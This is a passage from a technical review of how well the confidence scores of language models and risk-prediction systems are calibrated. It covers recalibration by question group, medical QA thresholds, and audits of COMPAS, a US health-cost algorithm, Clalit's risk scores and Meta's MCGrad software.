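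In August 2026, Nazzal reported an experiment in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, diagnosed each patient under three wordings of the prompt. The model was right in 101 of 108 trials (93.5%), excluding patients whose evidence was evenly balanced. Its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident by 15 percentage points overall.

Five of the model's seven errors came from one condition, in which moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression. In that condition the model was right in four of nine trials (44.4%), with an average confidence of 72.8%. A developer who saw only the overall result might raise every confidence score by 15 points, which would increase the overconfidence in this condition from 28 points to 43.

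In the mirror-image condition, with moderate evidence of depression and some conflicting signs of Alzheimer-type decline, the model made the opposite error. It was right in all nine trials at an average confidence of 75.6%. Pooling the two conditions gives 13 right answers out of 18, or 72%, at an average confidence of 74%, so the two errors almost cancel. Both errors probably arose because the model leaned towards depression when the evidence conflicted, as it also did in the evenly balanced cases.

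Nine trials are too few to establish the failure, however. An exact 95% confidence interval includes every true accuracy that would give a result at least this high, and a result at least this low, with a probability of 2.5% or more. For four right answers out of nine, the limits are the solutions of

$$\sum_{k=4}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}=0.025\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}=0.025,$$

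which are $p=0.137$ and $p=0.788$. The interval therefore runs from about 14% to 79%, and it includes the model's stated 72.8%. If the model's true accuracy in this condition were 72.8%, it would still get four or fewer right out of nine about 7% of the time.

Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the nine trials as independent. They were three patients under three wordings, and two wordings of the same case will often get the same answer. (At least one patient did get different diagnoses depending on the wording, since four isn't a multiple of three.) There were also 12 conditions with a right answer, which made it more likely that at least one would produce a bad result by chance.

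The model's confidence fell by about 5 points when the case description left out information, but by only about 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the evidence conflicted. These estimates use 45 trials of each kind. This broader pattern makes the failure more plausible, because a model that doesn't become less confident when symptoms point in two directions could easily be overconfident when it picks the wrong one. About 95 independent patients in the failing condition would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy there to within 10 points.

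The failure didn't occur in a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which got all 108 trials right at an average confidence of 78.6%. It was underconfident overall and made no errors that could be hidden. The smaller GPT-5-nano got only 71% right, and its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than that of GPT-4.1-nano, a model from an older generation. Nazzal concludes that researchers should measure the quality of a model's confidence directly instead of inferring it from the model's generation or test scores.

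### Evidence that errors can be even

Several of these results are evidence that not every model has large hidden errors. In 30 of the 48 combinations that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar searched, the algorithm either found no worse region or found one whose figure was within 0.06 of the overall figure. Qwen3 was almost as well calibrated in other languages as in English.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026), a study of risk communication, also provides contrary evidence. The study gave nine models lists of probabilities presented as the output of a forecasting program. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely the event was. The same probabilities appeared in six stories, about floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern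 lights.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and its score stayed nearly the same whichever story came with the numbers. It also chose the same phrase every time the same prompt was repeated. The story affected most of the other models, but no single subject was consistently worse than the rest, and the high-stakes subjects as a group weren't either.

Instead of ECE, this study uses a score that measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities, with a deduction for phrases it never uses. A model could therefore score well even if all its phrases were too strong. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues checked for this by comparing the phrases with ranges that experts had agreed on. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models they checked.

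The task is also much easier in one respect than judging an answer, because the prompt contained the probabilities. GPT-5.4 only had to put them into words, not estimate whether its own statements were true. A model could describe a 70% risk of cancer and a 70% chance of getting a restaurant table equally well, and still be far more overconfident in its medical answers than in its restaurant advice. The result does rule out a simpler problem, in which the mere mention of cancer makes GPT-5.4 describe the same probability differently.

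GPT-5.4 did poorly on the second half of the task, describing how certain the forecast itself was. It scored 0.37, or 0.57 under another definition of certainty, because it kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" no matter how tightly the probabilities clustered. No model used all seven certainty phrases.

### What these studies did not measure

None of the five studies tested a Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5, and the only evidence about its calibration is 108 trials on a single diagnostic question that was too easy for it. The large searches and comparisons all used open models with at most 33 billion parameters. A hospital therefore can't use these experiments to determine whether the confidence of the leading models of late 2026 is less reliable in medicine than elsewhere.

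The questions are also unlike the ones people ask. They come from exams, benchmarks, invented patients and simulated forecasts, so the share of each kind reflects what the researchers collected. A region with 40% of MMLU's questions might make up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, or most of it. To find out how many users a hidden error affects, researchers would have to run the same tests on a sample of real queries and pay experts to mark the answers.

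## Experiments that recalibrate language models group by group

A developer who knows that a model is overconfident on some kind of question can recalibrate its scores for that kind of question alone. Several teams have compared this with recalibrating all the answers together. The extra improvement is modest on average but can be large for the worst group.

### How researchers group prompts

A table of loan applicants has columns for age and sex, but a prompt is just text, so researchers have to create the groups. The easiest way is to use the subject labels that benchmarks such as MMLU provide. Ordinary users don't label their questions, so a deployed system needs another method.

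One option is to group questions by clustering their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Fedorova and colleagues compressed each question's embedding to 20 numbers and used a statistical method to find overlapping clusters. This gave them 39 topic groups for MMLU without using its subject labels. One group contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions.

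Another option is to group prompts by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it involves mathematics or is ambiguous. Detommaso and colleagues, who proposed this, note that people can understand these groups more easily than clusters. A developer can also add a group for children's doses by writing another question. But every new prompt then requires extra calls to a model, which may answer some of the questions wrongly.

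Groups can also depend on the task or the answer. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) defined groups by factors such as the complexity of the coding problem and the length of the code. Fedorova and colleagues used the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A second model answered ten questions about this reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or treated at least two answers as plausible.

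### The first tests on language models

Detommaso and colleagues introduced this kind of recalibration for language models in 2024. They tested four open models, now several generations old, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. They asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False" as the confidence score.

For MMLU, they had a model assign each question to a subject, recalibrated the scores using those groups, and then measured calibration within the benchmark's official subjects. The table gives squared calibration error, averaged over the four models.

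| Subject | Original scores | Recalibrated together | Recalibrated by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.0070 | 0.0064 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.0096 | 0.0085 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Average of 16 subjects | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.023 |

A single adjustment for all the answers cut the typical error in medicine from 25 points to 8.4, and recalibrating by group cut it to 8.0. Recalibrating by group gave the lower error in all 16 subjects, but the single adjustment achieved 94% of the average reduction, so most of the original error was evidently common to every subject.

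These results come from an improved version of the correction algorithm. The basic version had an average error of 0.041 and did worse than the single adjustment in 12 of the 16 subjects. It overfitted, correcting chance patterns in the data. The improved version corrects larger slices, such as all the answers in a group with scores of 0.6 or below instead of only those at 0.6. It also stops when the Brier score on separate data stops improving, but the larger slices account for most of the gain.

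A large improvement doesn't always make the scores informative. On MathQA, a set of math problems, both methods cut the Brier score from 0.377 to 0.173, but giving every answer a score of 22%, roughly the fraction that were right, would have done equally well.

### Groups that matter to users and groups that reveal errors

A developer may want to guarantee accurate confidence on medical questions because people act on the answers. Fedorova and colleagues call groups of questions like these "externally important", a category that resembles Höltgen's sets of interest. Nobody needs a similar guarantee for answers whose reasoning considered two options, but if the confidence scores for those answers are wrong, adding them as a group could still make the scores more accurate.

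Fedorova and colleagues call added groups "internally important" if they reveal errors that the original list misses. This means either that the algorithm would at some step correct an added group before any of the original ones, or that an added group would still be miscalibrated after the algorithm had finished with the original list. They prove that added groups can improve the final Brier score only if they are internally important.

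But meeting it doesn't guarantee an improvement. In one of their examples, three kinds of answer are equally common, and the original list has one group, containing kinds A and B.

| Kind of answer | Actually right | Original score | Corrected with one group | Corrected after adding "all answers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

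The algorithm always makes the most valuable correction available. When the list includes "all answers", it raises every answer scored at 20% to a score of 80%, because 80% of those answers are right. Kind B, whose answers are always wrong, then has the same score as kinds A and C, and the remaining error is small enough for the algorithm to stop. The final Brier score is 0.32, compared with 0.13 for the shorter list. Each correction improves the Brier score, but adding a group can still lead the algorithm to a worse final result.

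### Recalibrating by how the model reasoned

In October 2026, Fedorova and colleagues reported an experiment testing whether reasoning groups help in practice. Qwen3-8B answered the questions, and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, read its reasoning.

The computer-security answers discussed in the first section come from this experiment. There were only 87 of them, and they looked well calibrated until Fedorova and colleagues split them by whether the model's reasoning had weighed several plausible answers. The model was right in 17 of the 34 cases where it had, and in 48 of the 53 where it had not.

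If the smaller group's true accuracy had matched its average confidence of 75.6%, 17 or fewer correct answers out of 34 would occur about once in 900 tries. But 39 topics, ten confidence levels and ten questions about reasoning give 3,900 combinations to search, and if they all held enough answers, some would look this bad by chance. The Brier scores on thousands of separate test questions are better evidence.

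| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers instead of offering options. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% (PopQA) to 15.0% (MMLU-Pro). As in the 2024 tests, most of the total improvement (65% to 86%) came from recalibrating all the answers together.

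Fedorova and colleagues plotted answers with an original confidence of 90–100% from six MMLU topics, including nutrition and applied ethics. In all six topics, recalibrating all answers together left the model overconfident when its reasoning expressed uncertainty and underconfident when it didn't. This shared pattern explains why grouping answers by their reasoning could improve calibration within topics that the algorithm never used.

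The original scores were poor, which may have exaggerated the benefit of groups. Qwen3-8B got 83% of the MMLU questions right, so giving every answer a score of 83% would produce a Brier score of 0.139. Recalibrating the original scores together did only slightly better, at 0.137. Grouping might help less if the original scores already separated right answers from wrong ones.

Using a larger model to read the reasoning also helped. When Qwen3-8B classified its own reasoning instead, the combined correction reached 0.121 on MMLU rather than 0.112, and the improvement over topics alone was less than half as large. Using only the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think" worked slightly better than self-classification, at 0.118, so a developer could get much of the benefit without a second model.

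Average accuracy improved more reliably than calibration in the worst topic. On PopQA, the typical error in the worst topic was 66 points when all answers were recalibrated together. Topic groups reduced it to 30 points, reasoning groups to 44, and both kinds together to 31. On TriviaQA, adding reasoning groups to topic groups raised the worst topic's error from 21 points to 26, though the difference could be chance. A developer who needs accurate scores for medicine should therefore still include medicine on the list of groups.

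Small samples inflate these worst-topic errors. Fedorova and colleagues kept only topics with at least 1% of the calibration data, and a topic at that minimum would have about 40 of MMLU's 4,126 test answers. With 40 answers spread over ten confidence levels, even a perfectly calibrated model could appear to have a typical error of about 20 points.

They also tried using the method to predict whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe. Adding 15 questions about reasoning to the topic groups lowered the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.102, but the worst topic's typical error rose from 26 points to 33. Both experiments used Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether larger models' reasoning also reveals their errors.

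### When eight identical answers are wrong

Confidence based on repeated answers fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical system that asks a model each question eight times. If the answers differ, the system retrieves documents about the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions (59%), and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them.

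Agreement can't separate the 100 from the rest, because the model's answers were unanimous on all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether the eight explanations supported one another. They also had the model search for evidence against its answer and then answer eight more times. The majority answer changed on 14.0% of the questions with wrong unanimous answers and 4.2% of those with right ones.

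One question described a patient who had a stroke, spent a week in hospital and then developed pneumonia. All eight of the model's answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospitals. After receiving text about infections caught in hospital, the model gave the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*, all eight times.

Wang and colleagues left the scores unchanged and set a threshold below which the system would decline to answer and refer the question to a doctor. They wanted to keep the error rate among answered questions below a target. A simple method that used one threshold for all MedQA questions had an error rate of 15.7%, above its target of 10%. A stricter method, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration data support it with 95% confidence, found none for the pooled questions at any target they tried, from 5% to 20%.

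They then set separate thresholds for questions where the model agreed immediately and those where it agreed only after further rounds. The system declined to answer if the model never agreed. With a target of 15%, the system could answer 55% of the immediately unanimous questions, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Adding more calibration questions from the same kind of exam raised the share of immediately unanimous questions it could answer from 55% to 89%.

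Even "medical exam questions" was too broad a group. When Wang and colleagues pooled the unanimous questions from MedQA with those from the medical part of MMLU-Pro, the strict method again found no acceptable threshold. They attribute this to the different error rates, 13.4% on MedQA and 17.7% on MMLU-Pro. The added data made the result worse because it came from a different population.

The 15% target also applied only to the unanimous MedQA questions as a group. Within that group, emergency medicine had an error rate of 19.1% among answered questions, while the other ten specialties listed stayed below 15%. This difference could be due to chance. The model got 11 of the 42 unanimous emergency questions wrong. If its true error rate on them were the overall 13.4%, it would do that badly about 2% of the time. With 11 specialties, the chance that at least one would look that bad is roughly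 20%.

Emergency medicine doesn't have enough questions for its own threshold. The strict method tests 20 thresholds for each of two groups of questions, so it divides its 5% chance of a mistake by 40. Even if the model made no errors, the number of calibration questions $n$ would have to satisfy

$$0.85^n\le\frac{0.05}{40},$$

which requires at least 42. Wang and colleagues used half of their questions for calibration and half for testing, which leaves 21 from emergency medicine.

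Their results also make the very low MedMCQA scores in the previous section look more like a data problem. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B answered 28% of MedMCQA questions correctly. In this study, the same model agreed with itself immediately on 55% of the questions and was right on 78% of those, so it must have answered at least 43% of all the questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion parameters and used only multiple-choice questions. A doctor's questions don't usually come with four options.

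### When correcting by group adds little

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) present the strongest counter-evidence in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, mostly on small models that predict outcomes such as income or loan default from tables of personal data. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, usually based on characteristics such as race, sex and age.

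On four of the five tabular datasets, correcting neural networks, random forests and logistic regression by group lowered the worst group's calibration error by at most about a point. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications, it fell by 3 to 7 points. Models with poor overall calibration gained more, but isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts all the scores together without reversing the order of any two, often did nearly as well.

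Hansen and colleagues conclude that models with good overall calibration tend to be relatively well calibrated in every group. Engineers at Meta dispute this. Even in a model with low overall error, one group's error can be much higher. For the neural network on MEPS, a dataset from a survey of medical spending, overall calibration error was 2.4 points, but the worst group's error was 8.6. The best group correction lowered that only to 7.6, a change within the margin of error.

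There is a good reason to expect their result when a model is trained directly to predict the outcome. As in the multicalibration proof, correcting an average error of $g$ in a group with share $s$ lowers the Brier score by $sg^2$. If training has already found every adjustment that would lower the Brier score by more than $\eta$, then

$$sg^2\le\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g\le\sqrt{\eta/s}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$, the average error is at most 4.5 points in a group with half of the cases and 10 points in a group with a tenth, but it can reach 32 points in a group with 1%. Good training therefore protects large groups much better than rare ones. This protection also requires that the model's inputs reveal group membership and that new cases resemble the training data.

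A language model's confidence doesn't meet these conditions. Its training mainly rewards predicting text and writing replies that people prefer, not giving "True" a probability that matches its accuracy. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B's original Brier score was 0.382, worse than the 0.166 it would have received by giving every answer a confidence of 21%. Recalibrating all the answers together corrects the overall error but doesn't account for topic, which is why one PopQA topic was still off by 66 points.

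Hansen and colleagues found that groups helped more on images and text, where group correction reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. They grouped online comments by whether they contained words such as "Muslim" or "Black", and shop reviews by words such as "book" or "food". The largest model had only 90 million parameters.

| Task | Worst group before | Corrected by group | Isotonic regression |
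|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 6.0 points | 4.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Classifying shop reviews | 9.4 points | 4.7 points | 7.8 points |

For the comments, isotonic regression did better without using any groups. For the reviews, groups clearly helped, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a standard method such as isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group. That seems sensible for language models too, as long as the developer actually checks that group.

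Later tests on language models have been more favourable to calibrating by group. Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-Group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Text Generation*, found that using group information consistently improved calibration within groups for longer texts. Manggala and colleagues (2025), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, developed a method that calibrates scores within groups of questions and answers. They argue that average calibration is hard to interpret when making a decision. These results don't contradict those of Hansen and colleagues on tabular data, because the models and how the scores are produced are so different.

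### Domains without labelled answers

Almost all of these experiments used benchmarks with answer keys. A developer who wants to recalibrate a model's scores on questions about children's doses, or even just check them, has to find out which of the model's answers were right. Clustering can group unlabelled questions, but it can't determine how much to adjust their scores.

Fedorova and colleagues suggest that another language model could supply missing labels, but they advise caution because its judgements may differ from people's. In the thousand-answer example, 5 of the 20 answers about children's doses were right. If the judging model marked those 5 as right, along with 3 of the 15 wrong answers, recalibration would give the group a score of 40% (8 of the 20) instead of 25%. A test with the same judge would then show perfect calibration.

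*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* offers methods for data with weak labels, which carry less information than a plain right or wrong. The methods improved calibration in experiments on tabular data, photographs and online comments. The experiments didn't include answers from language models, where a judge model trained on similar text might make the same errors.

### Questions that change after deployment

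The guarantee from recalibration applies only to prompts like those in the calibration data, and Detommaso and colleagues warn that it doesn't cover prompts written to fool the model. Fedorova and colleagues tested recalibration on a different kind of question by correcting scores on one benchmark and applying the same corrections to another. The table gives three of the 12 Brier scores.

| Corrected using | Tested on | No correction | By topic | By topic and reasoning |
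|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.119 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.259 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.269 |

Corrections transferred well between the two similar exams. But the model got 21% of PopQA questions right and 83% of MMLU questions, so corrections learned on PopQA made its confidence scores on MMLU far too low. Correcting by topic was worse than no correction in three of the 12 tests. Correcting by both topic and reasoning group was always better than correcting by topic alone, and was worse than no correction in only one test. A reasoning group such as "expresses uncertainty" probably means much the same on any benchmark, but a new question may not fit any of the old topics.

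Medical questions can also be harder than the ones used to set the threshold. On MedXpertQA, a set written for specialists, Wang and colleagues found that all eight answers agreed immediately on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A hospital that set its threshold with MedQA would have no guarantee on questions like these.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tested models' confidence that their code was secure, both on single functions and on changes to whole software projects. Expected calibration error (ECE) was roughly three to four times as high for whole projects. Between 45% and 82% of the increase came from code that failed to build, which the researchers counted as insecure because they couldn't test it. Among code that did build, ECE was still 4 to 27 points higher than for single functions.

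These studies compared fixed sets of questions, and none followed a deployed model as its users changed. Wang and colleagues advise hospitals to recalibrate when their mix of cases shifts. A hospital could tell from the questions alone that more of them concerned emergencies, but it would need doctors to grade new answers before it could set a new threshold.

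## Observations of deployed systems: courts, hospitals and Meta

Courts and hospitals have to wait to find out whether their predictions were right, whereas benchmarks come with answer keys. But court and hospital records cover real people in the proportions in which they turn up. The best-studied deployed systems are risk scores rather than language models. A risk score estimates how likely an event is, such as a new arrest or a heart attack.

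### COMPAS by race and by sex

ProPublica analyzed two years of records on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the COMPAS reoffending score had unequal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that 44.9% of the black defendants who didn't reoffend had a high-risk label, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of black defendants had a low-risk label. A calibrated score can be expected to produce gaps like these when base rates differ between groups.

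A COMPAS score is a rank from 1 to 10, not a probability, so calibration across race here means that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often, whatever their race. Chouldechova plotted the reoffending rates at each score for black and white defendants in the county, and the rates were close.

The county had also recorded each defendant's sex. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) divided the cases by sex and found that the scores overstated women's risk relative to men's. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference held across the whole range of scores.

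A calibration check by race can easily miss errors by sex. Suppose women make up a fifth of the black defendants with a score of 7 and a fifth of the white ones, and that in each group 48% of the women and 62% of the men reoffend. Then about 59% of each race reoffend, so the score looks calibrated across race. But a judge who reads a 7 as a 59% risk overstates the women's risk by 11 points and understates the men's by 3.

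The error could decide whether a woman goes to jail before her trial. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's simplest model, a judge should detain a defendant whose risk exceeds the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs, the threshold is 50%. A judge using the pooled figure would then detain everyone who scored 7, while a judge using separate figures for each sex would detain only the men. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a rule that used sex could detain fewer people without reducing public safety.

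Each point on the graph is based on fairly few defendants. If the 7,214 defendants were spread evenly over the ten scores and a fifth of them were women, each score would have about 144 women, and chance alone could move the gap between the sexes by 9 percentage points either way. A single score would therefore give only a rough estimate of the gap. The finding is convincing because the same shift appears at score after score.

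Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted this in 2016, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel also mention anecdotes of judges elsewhere who mentally discount a woman's score.

A score that is calibrated across race can still make other errors. By Corbett-Davies and Goel's definition, a score would be calibrated even if it gave the safest defendants the highest risk scores, as long as it did so for every race. COMPAS is much better than that, but *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a model that ranked new defendants by their risk of violent crime more accurately than COMPAS did. That model was built from the records of 3,377 Broward County defendants, however, while COMPAS's makers hadn't trained it specifically for that county.

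All of these comparisons count a person as reoffending if the records show an offence, and the records depend on whom the police catch. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that black and white people who commit the same offence often have different chances of arrest, particularly for minor drug offences. Suppose 40% of each race reoffend, but the police catch three-quarters of the black reoffenders and half of the white ones. A score calibrated to arrests would give black defendants a risk of 30% and white defendants 20%, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. No choice of groups would reveal this error, because both figures would match the arrest records.

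### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

Nobody in Broward County can check arrests against actual crimes, but hospitals can sometimes check what patients cost against how ill they are, because they keep records of both.

Many US health systems run programmes that give their sickest patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They choose the patients using commercial algorithms that, by industry estimates, score about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of risk forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

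The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did this about equally well for both races.

| Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

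An auditor who checked the score against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. A multicalibration algorithm that included race among its groups would have raised black patients' predicted costs by only 3% or 4% relative to white patients'. But at the score that qualified patients for the programme, black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. They also had worse laboratory results at any given score, including higher blood sugar and more severe anaemia.

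The health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including poverty, difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are.

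To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That is the study's best-known result, but it overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the swaps use illnesses that nobody could have known about when calculating the scores. In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same data in the same way, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients given the highest predicted risk by each algorithm. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

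| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of black patients among those selected, but lowered the selected patients' share of costs by about a quarter. The best algorithm depends on the programme's purpose. Predicting cost is reasonable for a hospital that wants to save money, as Obermeyer and colleagues say. They describe the choice of outcome as perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm.

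The choice of outcome can therefore hide errors, as the choice of groups can. Even if the hospital had divided patients more finely, by race, sex, age and neighbourhood, a score calibrated for cost in every combination could still have put healthier white patients ahead of sicker black ones.

Illness is hard to measure too. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so it probably misses more illness among people who see doctors less, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The laboratory results partly address this problem, but they exist only for patients who had the tests. Using illness to select patients also assumes that the sickest people benefit most from extra care.

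The finding held beyond one hospital. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

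### Clalit's correction of medical risk scores

Obermeyer and colleagues compared two groups of patients, while researchers at Clalit Health Services, Israel's largest health-care provider, checked many overlapping groups at once. In 2020, the Clalit researchers reported testing an adapted version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm on two established risk scores. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture. They had records for 1,021,041 patients for the first score and 1,116,324 for the second, and formed groups from combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

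Before the correction, both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in a substantial portion of the groups. The researchers measured this with calibration in the large, which compares a group's average predicted risk with how often the event actually happened. After the correction, the variance of this measure across groups fell by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. These percentages overstate the improvement because variance is a squared quantity. The typical spread between groups, which is the square root of the variance, fell by 89% and 76%. These are still large improvements, and much larger than most of those in the benchmark experiments.

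Multiaccuracy limits only a group's average error (calibration in the large), so overestimates and underestimates within the group can still cancel. Clalit's researchers also looked at calibration at different levels of risk, but the reductions in variance don't measure it.

According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, a group needed at least 5,000 patients, or about 0.5% of the total, to have its scores corrected separately. In a community of 4,000 recent immigrants, members' scores could be corrected only as part of larger groups they belonged to, such as women over 60.

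A minimum of 5,000 patients makes sense because heart attacks and fractures are fairly rare. If 5% of a group have the event, 5,000 patients provide 250 events, enough to estimate the group's risk to within 0.6 percentage points. A group of 250 patients would provide only 12 or 13 events, and the margin would be 2.7 points, more than half the risk. Other researchers accept smaller groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) describes a multicalibration algorithm that skipped any group with less than 0.1% of the sample, to avoid fitting corrections to noise.

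Clalit's researchers fitted the corrections to 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. This guards against overfitting, but both sets came from the same population. According to the review, nobody had validated the corrections at an independent institution. The study shows that the corrected scores would have been more accurate, but because it was retrospective, it doesn't show that any patient got better treatment.

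Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), a team that included some of the same researchers, partly filled this gap in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*. They corrected models on one set of patients and tested them on a different population. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other simulated the effects of migration. On average, the correction still reduced the groups' mean error by 71.8% and the variance between groups by 70.7%. By the same conversion, the typical spread fell by 46%, well short of the reduction Clalit had found within one population.

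Other countries' records show why a hospital shouldn't simply copy Clalit's corrections. In California, the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated ten-year risk in every group, by amounts ranging from 68% for white women to 125% for black men, according to *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* (2024). In a second set of US patients, the overestimates ranged from 22% to 48%. Recalibration brought the average predictions closer to the observed risks in every group except white women. In Singapore, the version of the equations for white patients overestimated the risk for Chinese and Malay people, according to *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026). Recalibration corrected this well in one group of volunteers, but in a second it left some errors for Chinese men and women and for Malay women.

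Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Clalit's researchers used multicalibration in a live system to predict which patients were likely to die. They had no individual records of deaths to learn from, so they started from an existing model and adjusted its predictions to match the death rates that a Chinese report gave for each age group and sex (*Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*). They had planned to do the same for people with particular illnesses, but dropped the idea because they doubted the report's data on those illnesses. They therefore adjusted only for age and sex, although the algorithm was built to handle hundreds of overlapping groups.

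### Groups that Meta's software finds for itself

Clalit's researchers could choose groups from a short list of patient characteristics. Meta has hundreds of prediction models with different inputs, and its engineers often don't know which groups to check. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes software that needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country, and searches for the groups automatically. The software now corrects hundreds of models at Meta and produces more than a million predictions per second.

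MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. A tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, and the cases that end up together form a leaf. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the labelled cases for validation.
2. Fit trees that predict the outcome from the features and the model's current score, and use them to adjust the score.
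3. Repeat with the adjusted scores as the new input, and stop when another round would make predictions on the validation cases worse.
4. Refit the corrections on all the labelled cases, using the best number of rounds.

Including the current score among the inputs is what makes this multicalibration. A leaf can then contain, say, users over 50 in Brazil whose score is between 0.2 and 0.3, which is a slice in the sense of the earlier section. When the trees can find no more improvement, the average error in every such leaf is close to zero:

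$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\big]\approx 0,$$

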